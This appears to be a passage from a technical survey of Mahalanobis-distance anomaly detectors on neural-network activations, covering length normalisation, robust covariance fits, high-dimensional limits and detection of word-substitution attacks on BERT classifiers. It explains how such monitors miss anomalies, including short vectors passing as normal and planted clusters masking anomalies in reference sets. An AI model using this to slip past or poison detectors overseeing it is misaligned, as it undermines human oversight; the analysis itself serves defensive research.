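The two ViTs in the table have the same architecture and started from the same pretrained network, but the final training stage used different learning rates and image augmentations. The second classifies slightly better, yet its distances miss more than twice as many anomalies. A developer therefore can't infer from a model's accuracy or design whether its activations suit a Gaussian fit. Across five sets of anomalies, dividing each activation vector by its length reduced the average share of anomalies missed from 42.5% to 34.9%, and it helped 41 of the 44 models. Two of the three exceptions came from the "augreg" recipe, whose vectors already had regular lengths.

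### Why short vectors pass as normal

Müller and Hein tested the effect of length directly by multiplying the anomalies' vectors by a constant and leaving the normal ones unchanged. For SwinV2-B, the detector caught every anomaly at double length and none at half length or less, so it accepted even a vector of all zeros as a normal photograph.

The distance formula shows how this can happen. As a vector shrinks to zero, its d² approaches μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c, the squared distance between the origin and the nearest class mean. If activations are Gaussian with 1,024 coordinates, an ordinary image has a d² near 1,024 because it deviates a little from its class mean in every direction. The zero vector deviates only along the line from the class mean to the origin, so it is not flagged if that squared distance is below the threshold. Variation in the length of activation vectors makes this more likely,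 since it stretches the fitted scatter along the lines from the origin through the class means.

The ordinary Mahalanobis distance can miss images of a single colour, such as a black square, because they contain little for the network to respond to and often produce short vectors. Müller and Hein tested it on 17 kinds of synthetic noise image from an earlier benchmark, all of which any detector should catch. They counted a failure when it missed at least 10% of the images of one kind. The ordinary distance failed on 10 of the 17 kinds with SwinV2-B and on 14 with a ViT based on CLIP, a model trained on images and captions. When each vector was divided by its length, the distance passed on all 17 with both models.

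In most of the models that Müller and Hein examined, natural anomalies such as those in NINCO had vectors at least as long as those of normal images, so a rule that flagged short vectors would not work either.

### What robust weights could repair

Tyler's estimator also discards length, but it differs from this method in two ways. It measures length from the fitted centre in the fitted metric, whereas Müller and Hein use Euclidean distance from the origin. More importantly, Tyler's weights act only during the fit. A new input keeps its length when the detector scores it, so a short anomaly can still pass. Applying Tyler's version to new inputs would not help, because every input would then lie at the same distance from the centre. This comparison is based on the formulas, not on an experiment.

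A robust fit can correct a scatter matrix that heavy tails have inflated unevenly. Suppose that one of 100 independent coordinates has a variance of 1 in 99% of normal examples and 900 in the other 1%, while the rest always have a variance of 1. The ordinary variance of that coordinate is about 10, so an anomaly displaced by 6 along it adds only 3.6 to d², too little to notice against the usual random variation of about 14. The MCD would exclude most of the extreme examples and bring the variance back near 1, so the same anomaly would add about 36. If the tails were equally heavy in every direction, a robust fit would not change the ranking of inputs.

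Robust weights cannot make one ellipsoid fit several clusters. If two equal clusters have variance 1 and are centred at −5 and 5, the ordinary fit has its centre at 0 and a variance of 26, so the empty midpoint looks most normal. An MCD fit that keeps just over half the data describes one cluster and treats the other as outliers. Curved shapes cause similar trouble. If normal points lie on a ring, both kinds of fit give the empty centre the smallest distance.

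The chi-square threshold also fails when activations are not Gaussian, and a robust fit can make it worse. Suppose that activations with ten coordinates follow a t-distribution with five degrees of freedom. A cutoff meant to flag 2.5% of normal examples flags about 9% with the ordinary covariance. With a robust scatter matrix scaled to match the median distance, it flags about 18%, because extreme examples no longer inflate the matrix. Setting the threshold from held-out normal examples avoids this problem with either fit.

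Among studies of image features, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) come closest to a robust fit in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration*. They argue that outlying training images inflate the covariance in some directions and hide anomalies that lie along them, an effect known as masking. They shrink the covariance along the direction of each new input f, roughly by replacing Σ with Σ − ffᵀ, rather than giving the outlying images less weight. They restrict the change to the low-variance directions to preserve the main structure of the normal data. The method outperformed earlier detectors in most tests on two CIFAR models and five ImageNet models. But each new input alters the matrix used to score it, whether or not the training data contain outliers, so the gains do not establish that a robust fit would have helped.

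### Extreme coordinates in language models

Language model activations depart more sharply from a Gaussian distribution. *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (2023) defines an outlier dimension as a coordinate whose variance is at least five times the average. A massive activation, which is rarer and larger, is a single value with a magnitude above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same token's vector.

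*Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports running 5,000 texts through 24 models from eight families and finding massive activations in 20 of them. The largest values ranged from the hundreds in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models to 696,320 in Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, where the median magnitude in the same vector was 31. Model size alone did not explain the differences. Models that route each token through only some of their parameters had maximum activations 14 to 23 times lower than comparable models that use all of them.

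These values concentrate at one token position and hardly change from input to input, according to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026). *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) describes the same stability in Qwen3-4B, where the affected token's whole vector keeps nearly the same direction and length across inputs and middle layers. The values usually occur at the first token, but *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) also reports them at delimiters such as full stops and line breaks.

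Very large activation values can concentrate much of the variance in a few directions. In *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), one or two principal directions accounted for 50% to 90% of the variance in the middle layers of a Qwen2.5 model with values around 8,000. Models such as Llama-3-8B, whose values peaked at 30 to 40, needed hundreds of directions. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how evenly the variance spreads over directions in eight models and found a low point in the middle layers of every one.

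A large coordinate does no harm in itself. If one coordinate is 1,000 times larger than the rest in every vector, its fitted standard deviation is 1,000 times larger as well, and Σ⁻¹ cancels the factor exactly. The trouble starts when a reference set mixes vectors that contain a massive activation with vectors that do not, or contains it in varying amounts. How a detector turns a text into a point decides which of these happens:

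- **Averaging over tokens.** If the first token has a value of 10,000 in some coordinate and the other tokens have almost nothing there, the average is 100 for a text of 100 tokens and 10 for a text of 1,000. The coordinate has become a record of text length, and an unusually short text may look anomalous whatever it says.
- **Treating each token as a point.** The first tokens form a tight, distant cluster. In texts of 100 tokens they make up 1% of the data, and they inflate the variance along one direction, which hides anomalies there.
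- **Taking the last token.** This usually avoids the problem, but texts that end in a full stop and texts that do not may fall into separate clusters.

M-estimators would fail in the second case, even though it seems suited to a robust fit. With 4,096 coordinates, their breakdown point is at most 0.024%, far below the cluster's 1% share. The cluster also lies in a single direction, which is the arrangement they handle worst. An estimator that rejects distant points outright could exclude the cluster, but dropping those tokens is simpler because their positions are known in advance.

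Rounding error can also hide anomalies. If one coordinate is 696,320 in 1% of the vectors and near zero in the rest, its variance is about 5 × 10⁹. Single-precision arithmetic resolves about one part in ten million, so variances below roughly 500 are lost to rounding error. Kamoi and Kobayashi found the evidence of anomalies in those low-variance directions.

Dividing by length may not transfer well from image models either. Müller and Hein tested it only on image models. Rescaling individual coordinates doesn't change the Mahalanobis distance, but it does change ‖x‖. In a vector with one value of 10,000 and 4,000 values near 1, the large value determines almost all of the length. Rescaling each coordinate to unit variance first would reduce this effect.

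### How the scores rank against newer detectors

*MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) compares the main variants on common benchmarks. Its own method starts with the length-normalised distance and adds a multiple of the variance in an image's distances to the class means. A normal image tends to be close to one class mean and far from the others, so its distances vary more than those of an anomaly, which is more nearly equidistant. The table gives AUROCs, averaged over several sets of anomalies and, for ImageNet, over three networks.

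| Score | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's top probability | 0.808 | 0.899 | 0.787 |
| Mahalanobis, one mean per class | 0.802 | 0.881 | 0.669 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.834 | 0.918 | 0.784 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.878 | 0.908 | 0.828 |
| MahaVar | 0.886 | 0.911 | 0.838 |

The plain distance did worse than the classifier's top probability on all three benchmarks. Dividing by length accounts for most of the improvement, and the variance term adds about one point on ImageNet. That one-point gain may be slightly inflated, because Kim and Yoon set the variance term's weight with validation images from one of the sources that also supplied test anomalies.

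In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) ranked 22 scores and reported less favourable results for the Mahalanobis family as a whole. On smaller image collections, Mahalanobis++ beat the plain distance in 93% of comparisons with a convolutional network and 61% with a ViT, but was rarely in the group of best scores. On ImageNet, it ranked first in 34% of cases, more often than any other score, while the plain distance ranked first in 6%. Their ranking is not directly comparable with Kim and Yoon's because they used a different measure from AUROC and compared anomalies only with normal images that the classifier had labelled correctly.

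They also found that the plain distance on convolutional networks usually improved when they kept only the high-variance directions. Kamoi and Kobayashi observed the reverse with house numbers. The directions that contain the signal evidently depend on the network and the anomaly, so a developer without examples of the anomaly cannot easily identify them in advance.

Nearest-neighbour scores do not assume that activations are Gaussian. They measure the straight-line distance from a new vector to its k-th closest reference vector, usually after dividing both by their lengths, so they can handle activations that form clusters or curves. But they have no consistent advantage over Mahalanobis distances. Across Müller and Hein's 44 models, nearest neighbours missed 48.9% of anomalies on average, compared with 42.5% for the plain Mahalanobis distance and 34.9% for the normalised one. A likely reason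 is that straight-line distance gives little weight to low-variance directions.

Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues (2026), in *COMBOOD*, found that a nearest-neighbour score was more accurate than a Mahalanobis distance with a regularised covariance, and that the sum of the two was more accurate still in most settings. For the Mahalanobis distance, they used only the smallest and largest values at each layer, transformed to make their distribution more symmetric. This brings the values closer to Gaussian before the fit instead of correcting for their non-Gaussian shape afterwards.

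A contaminated reference set would also weaken nearest-neighbour detection. If the set contains at least k bad examples of one kind, a new anomaly of that kind has k close neighbours and scores as normal. With k = 10, ten planted examples in a set of a million would be enough. Even an ordinary Gaussian fit would handle this case better, because ten examples in a million barely move its mean or covariance.

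## What happens to distances in hundreds or thousands of dimensions

The Mahalanobis distance has problems in thousands of dimensions, even if the activations are Gaussian. An anomaly in only a few coordinates is hard to detect amid the random variation of all the others, and estimating Σ takes a very large reference set. Robust estimators also lose much of their protection, and fewer bad examples are enough to mask an anomaly. These problems have different remedies, so it helps to measure each separately. Figures below without a named source are calculations for Gaussian data, not experimental results.

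### A shift in one direction gets diluted

If μ and Σ are known exactly, a normal point's d² has mean p and standard deviation √(2p). An anomaly that shifts points by δ standard deviations along one direction raises the mean by δ². For half of the shifted points to exceed a threshold that flags 1% of normal points, δ² must be roughly 2.33 × √(2p).

| Coordinates (p) | d² of normal points (mean ± standard deviation) | Threshold for 1% false alarms | Shift needed to flag half |
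|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 ± 14 | 136 | 6 |
| 768 | 768 ± 39 | 862 | 10 |
| 4,096 | 4,096 ± 91 | 4,310 | 15 |

A developer who knew the direction of the shift in advance and measured only that direction would need a shift of just 2.3 standard deviations, whatever the value of p. Monitoring every direction at once requires a larger shift, but its size grows only as the fourth root of p, so 41 times as many coordinates require a shift 2.5 times as large.

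Dilution makes an anomaly harder to detect only if the anomaly is confined to a few coordinates. When coordinates are uncorrelated, their squared shifts add up, so a shift of 0.23 standard deviations in each of 4,096 coordinates is as easy to detect as a shift of 15 standard deviations in one. The Mahalanobis distance would flag half of the points with the spread-out shift, even though no single coordinate would look unusual.

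### Estimating the covariance takes many examples

A covariance matrix for 4,096 coordinates has 8.4 million distinct entries. Subtracting the mean from n reference vectors leaves them spanning at most n − 1 directions. If n is no larger than the number of coordinates, p, the reference set has no variation in at least one direction. The fitted variance there is zero, and computing d² would require dividing by it. With 1,000 examples and 4,096 coordinates, there are at least 3,097 such directions.

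If n is only a little larger than p, the inverse exists but is misleading. The fit adapts to accidental patterns in the reference set, so some directions look much narrower than they are, and new points stick out along them. The average d² of a new normal point is then larger than p by a factor of about

(n − 1) / (n − p − 2).

For p = 4,096, this factor is 5.5 with 5,000 reference examples and 1.09 with 50,000.

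The reference examples show no such inflation. Their average d² is always p(n − 1)/n, regardless of the data. With 5,000 examples, they would average about 4,095, while new normal examples would average about 22,700. A threshold based on the reference examples would therefore flag every new input, normal or not, so the basic detector sets its threshold on normal examples held out from the fit.

Setting the threshold on held-out data restores the intended false alarm rate but not all of the lost sensitivity, because a poor estimate of Σ also makes the scores noisier. Random matrix theory, which describes the eigenvalues of large random matrices, implies that the shift needed for detection grows by a factor of (1 − p/n)^(−1/4). At p = 4,096, the required shift rises from 15 standard deviations to 22 with 5,000 examples and hardly changes with 50,000.

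### The smallest detectable distance

In *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022) simulated these problems for sizes typical of image classifiers. They drew n training points and n test points from the same Gaussian, with uncorrelated coordinates of variance 1. They fitted μ and Σ to the training points and compared the training points' distances with the test points' distances. They then added anomalies from a Gaussian with a shifted centre.

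With 2,000 coordinates and 5,000 training points, they concluded that the distance d can reveal an anomaly only if it exceeds about 62. With 20,000 training points, this threshold fell to about 50. Most of that distance is ordinary variation, since the inflation formula gives a new normal point a d of about 58 with 5,000 training points and 47 with 20,000. For an anomaly to reach the threshold on average, its centre must be shifted by about 17.5 standard deviations with 5,000 training points, or 16 with 20,000. Quadrupling the training data made little difference to the smallest detectable shift.

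The same is true of Maciejewski and colleagues' simulation with a shift of 8. With n at 5,000, they found that the distance could not distinguish anomalies from new normal points. Their measure of separation rose from 39 to 154 when they increased n to 50,000, which they attribute to a more stable fit. But the measure is a t-statistic, which also grows with the number of points tested. If each group had n points, correcting for this gives a separation of 0.78 standard deviations at n = 5,000 and 0.97 at n = 50,000, or AUROCs of about 0.71 and 0.75. Even a perfect fit would reach an AUROC of only 0.76, so the main obstacle was dilution, which more data could not have removed. At a shift of 32, the anomalies were easy to distinguish even with the imperfect fit.

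The same shift of 8 gave a separation of 95 without correlations, but 1,278 when 1,000 of the coordinates had a correlation of 0.5 in the normal data and none in the anomalies. The separation grew because the anomalies broke a pattern that spanned 1,000 coordinates, and the small deviations added up.

Another simulation compared the Mahalanobis distance with the local outlier factor (LOF), which checks whether a point lies in a sparser region than its nearest neighbours. The normal data formed two clusters with 1,000 training points each. With 2,000 coordinates, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of about 0.5 and LOF's was above 0.8. This failure is expected because 2,000 points around two fitted means span at most 1,998 directions, so the shared covariance has no inverse. With 10,000 points per cluster, the gap narrowed. The simulation also favoured LOF because LOF uses straight-line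 distances, which suit coordinates that are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The simulated coordinates met those conditions, but real activations would not.

Maciejewski and colleagues also fitted the MCD. New normal points lay even farther out than with the ordinary fit, including when n was more than five times p. They concluded that the robust estimator is unsuitable for high-dimensional data, but the experiment doesn't support a conclusion that strong. The simulated data contained no outliers, so leaving points out could only make the MCD less accurate, and a threshold set on held-out data would correct for the inflated distances. The result does show that the robust fit loses more accuracy relative to the ordinary fit as p grows.

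On real image features, the ranking of methods varied from case to case. The table gives AUROCs for a network with 2,048 features trained on CIFAR-10 and one with 1,664 features trained on CIFAR-100.

| Normal data and anomalies | Straight-line distance | Variances only | Shared covariance | One covariance per class | LOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 0.930 | 0.866 | 0.911 | 0.893 | 0.930 |
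| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.874 | 0.863 | 0.782 | 0.859 | 0.872 |
| CIFAR-100, house numbers | 0.752 | 0.859 | 0.818 | 0.813 | 0.835 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 0.733 | 0.698 | 0.657 | 0.694 | 0.734 |

Estimation error cannot explain the weakest CIFAR-10 result. The shared covariance used all 50,000 training images for 2,048 features, so estimation error inflates the distances of new points by only about 4%. It still did worse against CIFAR-100 than separate covariances fitted to 5,000 images each. The shape of the features, or dilution, must have mattered more.

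### Smooth weights become nearly flat

In 4,096 dimensions, the M-estimators' breakdown point is at most one bad observation in 4,097, so 13 bad examples, arranged in the worst way, could break a fit to 50,000 examples.

Less extreme contamination also causes trouble, because good and bad examples get nearly the same weight when p is large. As p grows, the d² of normal points concentrates around p. With 4,096 coordinates, 98% of normal points lie within about 5% of that value, so Student-t weights with five degrees of freedom give nearly all of them a weight between 0.95 and 1.05. A bad example shifted by 15 standard deviations has a d² of about 4,320 under an accurate fit, and its weight is still 0.95, so it affects the estimate almost as much as any other example would.

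*Large-dimensional behavior of regularized Maronna's M-estimators of covariance matrices* (Auguin, Morales-Jimenez and colleagues, 2018) shows that when the data are clean and p and n grow together with p/n fixed below 1, M-estimators approach a constant multiple of the ordinary covariance, whichever weight function they use. They therefore need just as many examples as the ordinary covariance does. The theorem assumes that the data are mixtures of independent coordinates without very heavy tails. This excludes vectors whose lengths vary as much as they do in some image classifiers, where robust and ordinary fits can still differ.

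In the same work, a simulation with 50 coordinates and 200 examples shows that robust weights can make the covariance estimate worse. Normal points and outliers had the same centre but different correlations. When the outliers were typically farther from the centre than normal points in the fitted metric, Huber's and Tyler's weights both reduced their influence. When Auguin and colleagues swapped the two groups, the outliers were closer to the centre. Tyler's estimator then gave them extra weight, so they distorted it more than the ordinary covariance. Huber's estimator did about as well as the ordinary covariance for small amounts of contamination.

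S-estimators have a related problem, which David Rocke identified in 1996. They choose the location and scatter that minimise a robust measure of the overall size of the distances, and their breakdown point can approach 50% in any dimension. But with the popular bisquare weights, which fall smoothly to zero at a cutoff, the estimator turns into the ordinary covariance as the number of coordinates grows, so its efficiency on clean data rises. Maronna and Yohai found that this efficiency was 43% with 2 coordinates, 93% with 10 and 99% with 50.

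When nearly all normal points have a d² close to p, the equation that gives the estimator its 50% breakdown point puts the cutoff at about 4.8p. With 4,096 coordinates, a bad example would have to be shifted by about 125 standard deviations to get no weight.

Maronna and Yohai searched for the outlier position that caused the largest average error in the scatter estimate. They measured error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect estimate. With 10% contamination and ten examples per coordinate, the worst error of the bisquare S-estimator grew from 1.1 at p = 5 to 18.4 at p = 30. For the MCD it grew from 2.0 to 17.7, and for Rocke's estimator only from 1.3 to 3.0. Rocke's weights fall to zero just above the typical distance, and the band of distances with nonzero weight narrows as p grows. At p = 4,096, a cutoff that excludes 1% of normal points would lie only 5% above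 the typical d². The experiments covered at most 30 coordinates, so it is unclear how well Rocke's estimator would work on activations.

### The MCD needs even more data

The MCD avoids the problem of flat weights because it rejects distant points outright, but it needs the number of observations in its subset, h, to be larger than the number of dimensions, p. *The Minimum Regularized Covariance Determinant estimator* (Boudt, Rousseeuw and colleagues, 2017) explains that otherwise the covariance matrix of every subset of h observations has determinant zero, so minimising the determinant can't single out a subset. The paper cites a rule of thumb that n should exceed 5p, which means more than 20,480 examples for 4,096 coordinates.

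A small n also lowers the breakdown point. For any covariance estimator whose results do not depend on how the coordinates are scaled or mixed, the breakdown point is at most (n − p + 1)/2 observations, rounded down (Hubert, Raymaekers and Rousseeuw, 2026, *Cellwise Outliers*). With 4,096 coordinates, this maximum is 46% of the data for 50,000 examples, but only 9% for 5,000.

Practical algorithms lack even these guarantees. According to *Outlier detection in non-elliptical data by kernel MRCD* (2020), fast approximations to the MCD have no provable breakdown point, although they resist outliers well in simulations.

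### Errors in single coordinates contaminate whole rows

The MCD classifies each observation as good or bad in its entirety. This works badly if errors strike individual coordinates. If each value is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, the share of observations with at least one wrong value is

1 − (1 − ε)^p.

If each value in the data has an independent 1% chance of being contaminated (ε = 1%), 63% of observations contain at least one contaminated value at p = 100 dimensions. At p = 768, only about one observation in 2,250 has none, so any subset containing half of the data must include contaminated observations.

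Alqallaf, Van Aelst and colleagues demonstrated the failure in *Propagation of outliers in multivariate data* (2009), using 100 observations of 15 coordinates. They added a constant to 15% of the values in each coordinate, which left fewer than 10% of the rows clean on average. As they increased the constant, the error in the MCD's location estimate grew without bound, while the separate medians of each coordinate hardly changed.

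The MCD fails because it is affine equivariant, meaning that its result does not depend on how the coordinates are mixed. Rotating the data turns one wrong value into small errors in every coordinate, and an affine equivariant method must treat the rotated and original data alike. Alqallaf and colleagues proved that a wide class of such estimators breaks down once the share of wrong values per coordinate exceeds 1 − (1/2)^(1/p), where p is the number of coordinates. This threshold is 0.7% for 100 coordinates and 0.017% for 4,096.

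It is less clear whether this matters for neural networks. Independent errors are a natural model of faulty sensors, but a network computes all the coordinates of an activation together, so an odd input will usually change many of them at once. Massive activations affect only a few coordinates, but they tend to be the same few each time. Contamination of whole rows therefore seems a more realistic worry for most reference sets.

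Some robust methods remove individual outlying values rather than whole observations. One of them, cellMCD, maximises the likelihood of the values it keeps, with a penalty for each value it removes. By default, it keeps at least 75% of the values in each coordinate. Hubert and colleagues report in their 2026 review that most covariance methods of this kind are practical only up to about 20 dimensions. For data with far more dimensions, they recommend wrapping, which transforms each coordinate to limit the influence of extreme values before an ordinary analysis. One application of wrapping had 921,600 dimensions.

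The componentwise procedure of Chakraborty and colleagues also scales well. It robustly estimates each coordinate's mean and variance, then the correlation of each pair. These small estimation problems can all run in parallel, but 4,096 coordinates have 8.4 million pairs. The procedure can run when p is larger than n, although Chakraborty and colleagues say this setting needs additional regularisation, which they leave to later work.

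### Fewer bad examples are enough for masking

Under an ordinary fit, masking limits the amount a tight cluster can add to its members' d² to at most (1 − ε)/ε, where ε is the cluster's share of the reference set. With 4,096 coordinates, the threshold is about 215 above the typical d², so a typical member cannot reach it if the cluster makes up more than 0.46% of the reference set. The corresponding shares are 1.0% for 768 coordinates and 2.6% for 100.

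Some members of the cluster still exceed the threshold by chance. At p = 4,096, a detector would flag about 10% of new examples from an infinitely distant cluster that made up 1% of the reference set. If the cluster made up 5% of the reference set, the detector would flag 1.6% of them, barely more than the 1% of normal examples it flags by mistake.

A robust fit could help a lot here, even with less distant clusters. Suppose the cluster is 15 standard deviations away and makes up 1% of the reference set. A fit to the clean examples alone would flag half of new examples from that cluster, while the ordinary fit would flag about 6%.

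The robust fit would have to identify the bad examples using distances that they have already distorted. Student-t weights would barely downweight the cluster at first, since its members would have a weight of about 0.98 under the ordinary fit. The MCD's concentration step would do better. With h = 0.75n, the first step from the ordinary fit would keep 75% of the normal examples but only 47% of the cluster, and further steps would reduce the cluster's share again. This calculation assumes that n is so much larger than p that estimation error is negligible.

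### Remedies and what they cost

A larger reference set is the simplest way to reduce estimation error. A developer can often produce more activations by running the model on more text, and a 4,096 × 4,096 covariance matrix takes only about 134 megabytes in double precision. But more data does not reduce dilution, and it does not remove masking if the share of bad examples stays the same. Filtering algorithms can prevent the error caused by contamination from growing with the dimension p.

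Keeping only the top k principal components, the directions with the most variance, reduces both dilution and estimation error. If an anomaly lies entirely within the top 100 of 4,096 directions, the shift needed to detect it falls from 15 standard deviations to 6. If it lies entirely outside them, the projection removes it. An anomaly spread evenly over all whitened directions keeps on average only 2.4% of its squared shift, so its total shift would need to be about 38 standard deviations.

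Projection therefore assumes that anomalies lie mostly along the directions in which normal data vary most. That assumption would have failed for the CIFAR-10 network, in which the low-variance directions contained nearly all the evidence about house numbers. Contamination can also affect which directions are kept, because a large, distant cluster creates a new high-variance direction.

**Shrinkage.** Ledoit and Wolf's method from 2004 replaces the sample covariance S with

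(1 − β)S + βsI,

where s is the average variance, I is the identity matrix and β is a number between 0 and 1 that the method computes from the data. Any β above zero makes the matrix invertible, even when n is smaller than p. It also widens directions that look narrow only by accident.

Shrinkage also widens directions that really are narrow. If s is 1 and β is 0.1, a direction with a true variance of 0.01 gets a variance of 0.109. A shift of 10 standard deviations along it then adds about 9 to d² instead of 100. The method chooses β to minimise the squared error of the matrix entries, which depends mostly on the large variances. But d² uses the inverse of the matrix, so it depends mostly on the small ones. The best β for estimating the matrix may therefore not be the best for detecting anomalies.

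Shrinkage provides no robustness. Auguin and colleagues studied M-estimators that include the same kind of shrinkage. On clean data with the best setting, all of them matched the accuracy of the ordinary covariance with shrinkage.

**The regularised MCD.** Boudt and colleagues combine shrinkage with hard rejection in the minimum regularised covariance determinant (MRCD). The procedure first standardises each coordinate with its median and a robust measure of spread. For any subset H of h observations, it then computes

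K(H) = ρT + (1 − ρ)c S(H),

where S(H) is the subset's covariance, c is the MCD's usual correction factor and T is a fixed target, such as the identity matrix. It chooses the subset for which K(H) has the smallest determinant. Boudt and colleagues proved that concentration steps still never increase this determinant. They recommend the smallest ρ that keeps the largest eigenvalue of the regularised matrix at no more than 50 times the smallest.

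In the paper's simulations, the coordinates had a standard deviation of 1, and the outliers lay 50 units from the centre along the direction in which the normal data varied least. The table gives the mean squared error of the covariance entries for 200 observations with 400 coordinates.

| Method | Clean data | 20% outliers | 40% outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledoit–Wolf | 0.0007 | 3.0 | 14.7 |
| MRCD, h = 0.75n | 0.0053 | 0.0062 | 0.58 |
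| MRCD, h = 0.5n | 0.0083 | 0.0097 | 0.011 |

The MRCD withstood the outliers as long as h did not exceed the number of clean observations, but on clean data its error was about 8 to 12 times that of Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage. The outliers were more than 50 standard deviations away in their direction, so the simulation does not test the subtler contamination that could be enough to mask an anomaly at p = 4,096.

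The method also worked on a real data set of 39 gasoline samples, each measured at 226 wavelengths. Six samples contained added ethanol. Boudt and colleagues increased h one observation at a time and saw the fit change abruptly at h = 34, so they chose h = 33. The resulting distances clearly flagged all six samples with added ethanol.

Language model activations would need a large adjustment to meet the limit on the eigenvalues. Suppose that, after standardisation, one direction contains half of the total variance of 4,096 coordinates. Its variance is then 2,048, and the others average 0.5. To bring the ratio down to 50, the method must in effect add about 42 to every variance. The other 4,095 directions would then have nearly the same variance, and along them the Mahalanobis distance would be close to a rescaled straight-line distance.

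## Detecting altered texts with a robust fit to BERT features

The MCD needs enough examples per coordinate, so it helps to reduce the number of coordinates before the fit. In *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022) combined dimension reduction with the MCD to find texts that an attacker had altered to fool a classifier. They call this method robust density estimation (RDE). Their models, BERT and RoBERTa, are small and old by current standards. But they scored the same texts with an ordinary fit, with dimension reduction alone, and with dimension reduction followed by the MCD, so their comparison is directly relevant to whether a robust fit helps.

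### The attacks and the test

An attacker swaps words for near-synonyms until the classifier changes its answer, while trying to preserve the meaning. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, give an example in which "fraud squad chief" became "hoax battalion leiter". Yoo and colleagues used four attack programs:

- **TextFooler** finds the words that matter most to the classifier and replaces them with synonyms.
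- **PWWS** takes its synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database.
- **BAE** uses a BERT model to propose words that fit the context.
- **TF-adj** is TextFooler with stricter limits on how much the meaning may change.

TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy on IMDB film reviews from 91.9% to 0.6%, whereas TF-adj cut it only to 84.2%.

The classifiers labelled IMDB reviews, Yelp restaurant reviews and the much shorter film reviews in SST-2 as positive or negative, and sorted AG-News items into four topics. The tests covered 30 of the 32 combinations of four datasets, four attacks and two models, because TF-adj succeeded too rarely on SST-2. The anomalies were altered texts that had changed the classifier's answer, and the normal examples were a roughly equal number of unaltered test texts.

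### The pipeline

1. Run the classifier on 8,000 of its own training texts and take the 768 features from its last layer.
2. Reduce the 768 features to 100 with kernel PCA.
3. Fit a location μ_c and scatter Σ_c to each class c with the MCD.
4. Process each new text in the same way, and compute its likelihood under the Gaussian for the class that the classifier predicts. Flag the text if the likelihood is low.

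An altered review that the classifier now labels positive is therefore compared with genuine positive reviews. Each class has its own scatter matrix Σ, so the log |Σ| term in the Gaussian likelihood differs between classes. A text in a widely spread class has a slightly lower likelihood than one at the same Mahalanobis distance in a compact class.

Kernel PCA finds the directions with the most variance after a nonlinear transformation of the data. The transformation depends on a similarity between pairs of vectors, exp(−γ‖x − y‖²), which is 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 as they move apart. A text's new coordinates are weighted sums of its similarities to the reference texts. Because similarities never fall below 0, a reference text with extreme features cannot end up arbitrarily far from the rest. Kernel PCA may therefore make some outliers less extreme before the MCD is fitted,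 to a degree that depends on γ. This follows from the formula, but Yoo and colleagues did not test it separately.

If the classes are balanced, the 8,000 texts include about 4,000 per class in the two-class datasets and 2,000 per class in AG-News. After the reduction, that is about 40 or 20 examples per coordinate, well above the rule of thumb of five. With all 768 features, there would be only about 5.2 or 2.6. Yoo and colleagues used the default subset size for the MCD, h = (n + p + 1)/2, which here is just over half of each class.

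Other researchers have reused RDE as an uncertainty score. For example, *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts* (2025) uses it for diagnoses from medical texts, and *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) uses it for generated answers.

### How much each step adds

The table shows some of the results, including cases where the MCD made detection worse. In each cell, the three values are for the ordinary fit to 768 features, an ordinary fit after kernel PCA, and the MCD after kernel PCA.

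| Model, texts and attack | AUROC | Recall at a 10% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, IMDB, TextFooler | 0.945 → 0.968 → 0.977 | 86.3% → 96.3% → 96.6% |
| RoBERTa, SST-2, TextFooler | 0.844 → 0.878 → 0.904 | 44.2% → 63.2% → 74.1% |
| BERT, AG-News, PWWS | 0.920 → 0.956 → 0.954 | 70.4% → 89.8% → 88.7% |
| RoBERTa, AG-News, PWWS | 0.929 → 0.948 → 0.939 | 78.6% → 84.1% → 84.5% |
| RoBERTa, AG-News, TextFooler | 0.941 → 0.961 → 0.957 | 82.5% → 90.5% → 92.9% |
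| RoBERTa, AG-News, BAE | 0.915 → 0.939 → 0.953 | 68.1% → 77.8% → 89.3% |

Yoo and colleagues reported all three versions for 22 of the 30 combinations. Across those 22, kernel PCA raised the AUROC by an average of 0.033 and recall by an average of 15.8 percentage points. The MCD raised the AUROC by another 0.010 and recall by another 3.7 percentage points. Kernel PCA thus accounts for about four fifths of the improvement in each measure, and it helped in every case. The MCD lowered the AUROC in four cases, all on AG-News with TextFooler or PWWS, by at most 0.009.

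In some cases, the MCD had a large effect on recall that does not show in the averages. For RoBERTa on AG-News with BAE, it added 11.5 percentage points, more than kernel PCA did, though the results varied a lot between repetitions. With TextFooler on the same model and dataset, the MCD lowered the AUROC but raised recall. It must therefore have helped at low false positive rates and hurt at higher ones, which few users would choose. Even a 10% false positive rate is too high for many monitors, and the published comparison does not give recall at 1%.

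Yoo and colleagues also tried ordinary PCA on IMDB, without the MCD. It raised the AUROC by an average of 1.3 points over the fit to all 768 features. Switching to kernel PCA added another 1.6 points, and the MCD then added 0.8. The nonlinear transformation therefore contributed at least as much to the gain from kernel PCA as dropping dimensions did.

These figures depend on the order of the steps, because Yoo and colleagues never applied the MCD to the full set of features. They also omitted the middle version for Yelp, where the gain was largest. With BERT and TextFooler, the AUROC there rose from 0.665 to 0.964, but the published results don't show how much of that gain came from the MCD.

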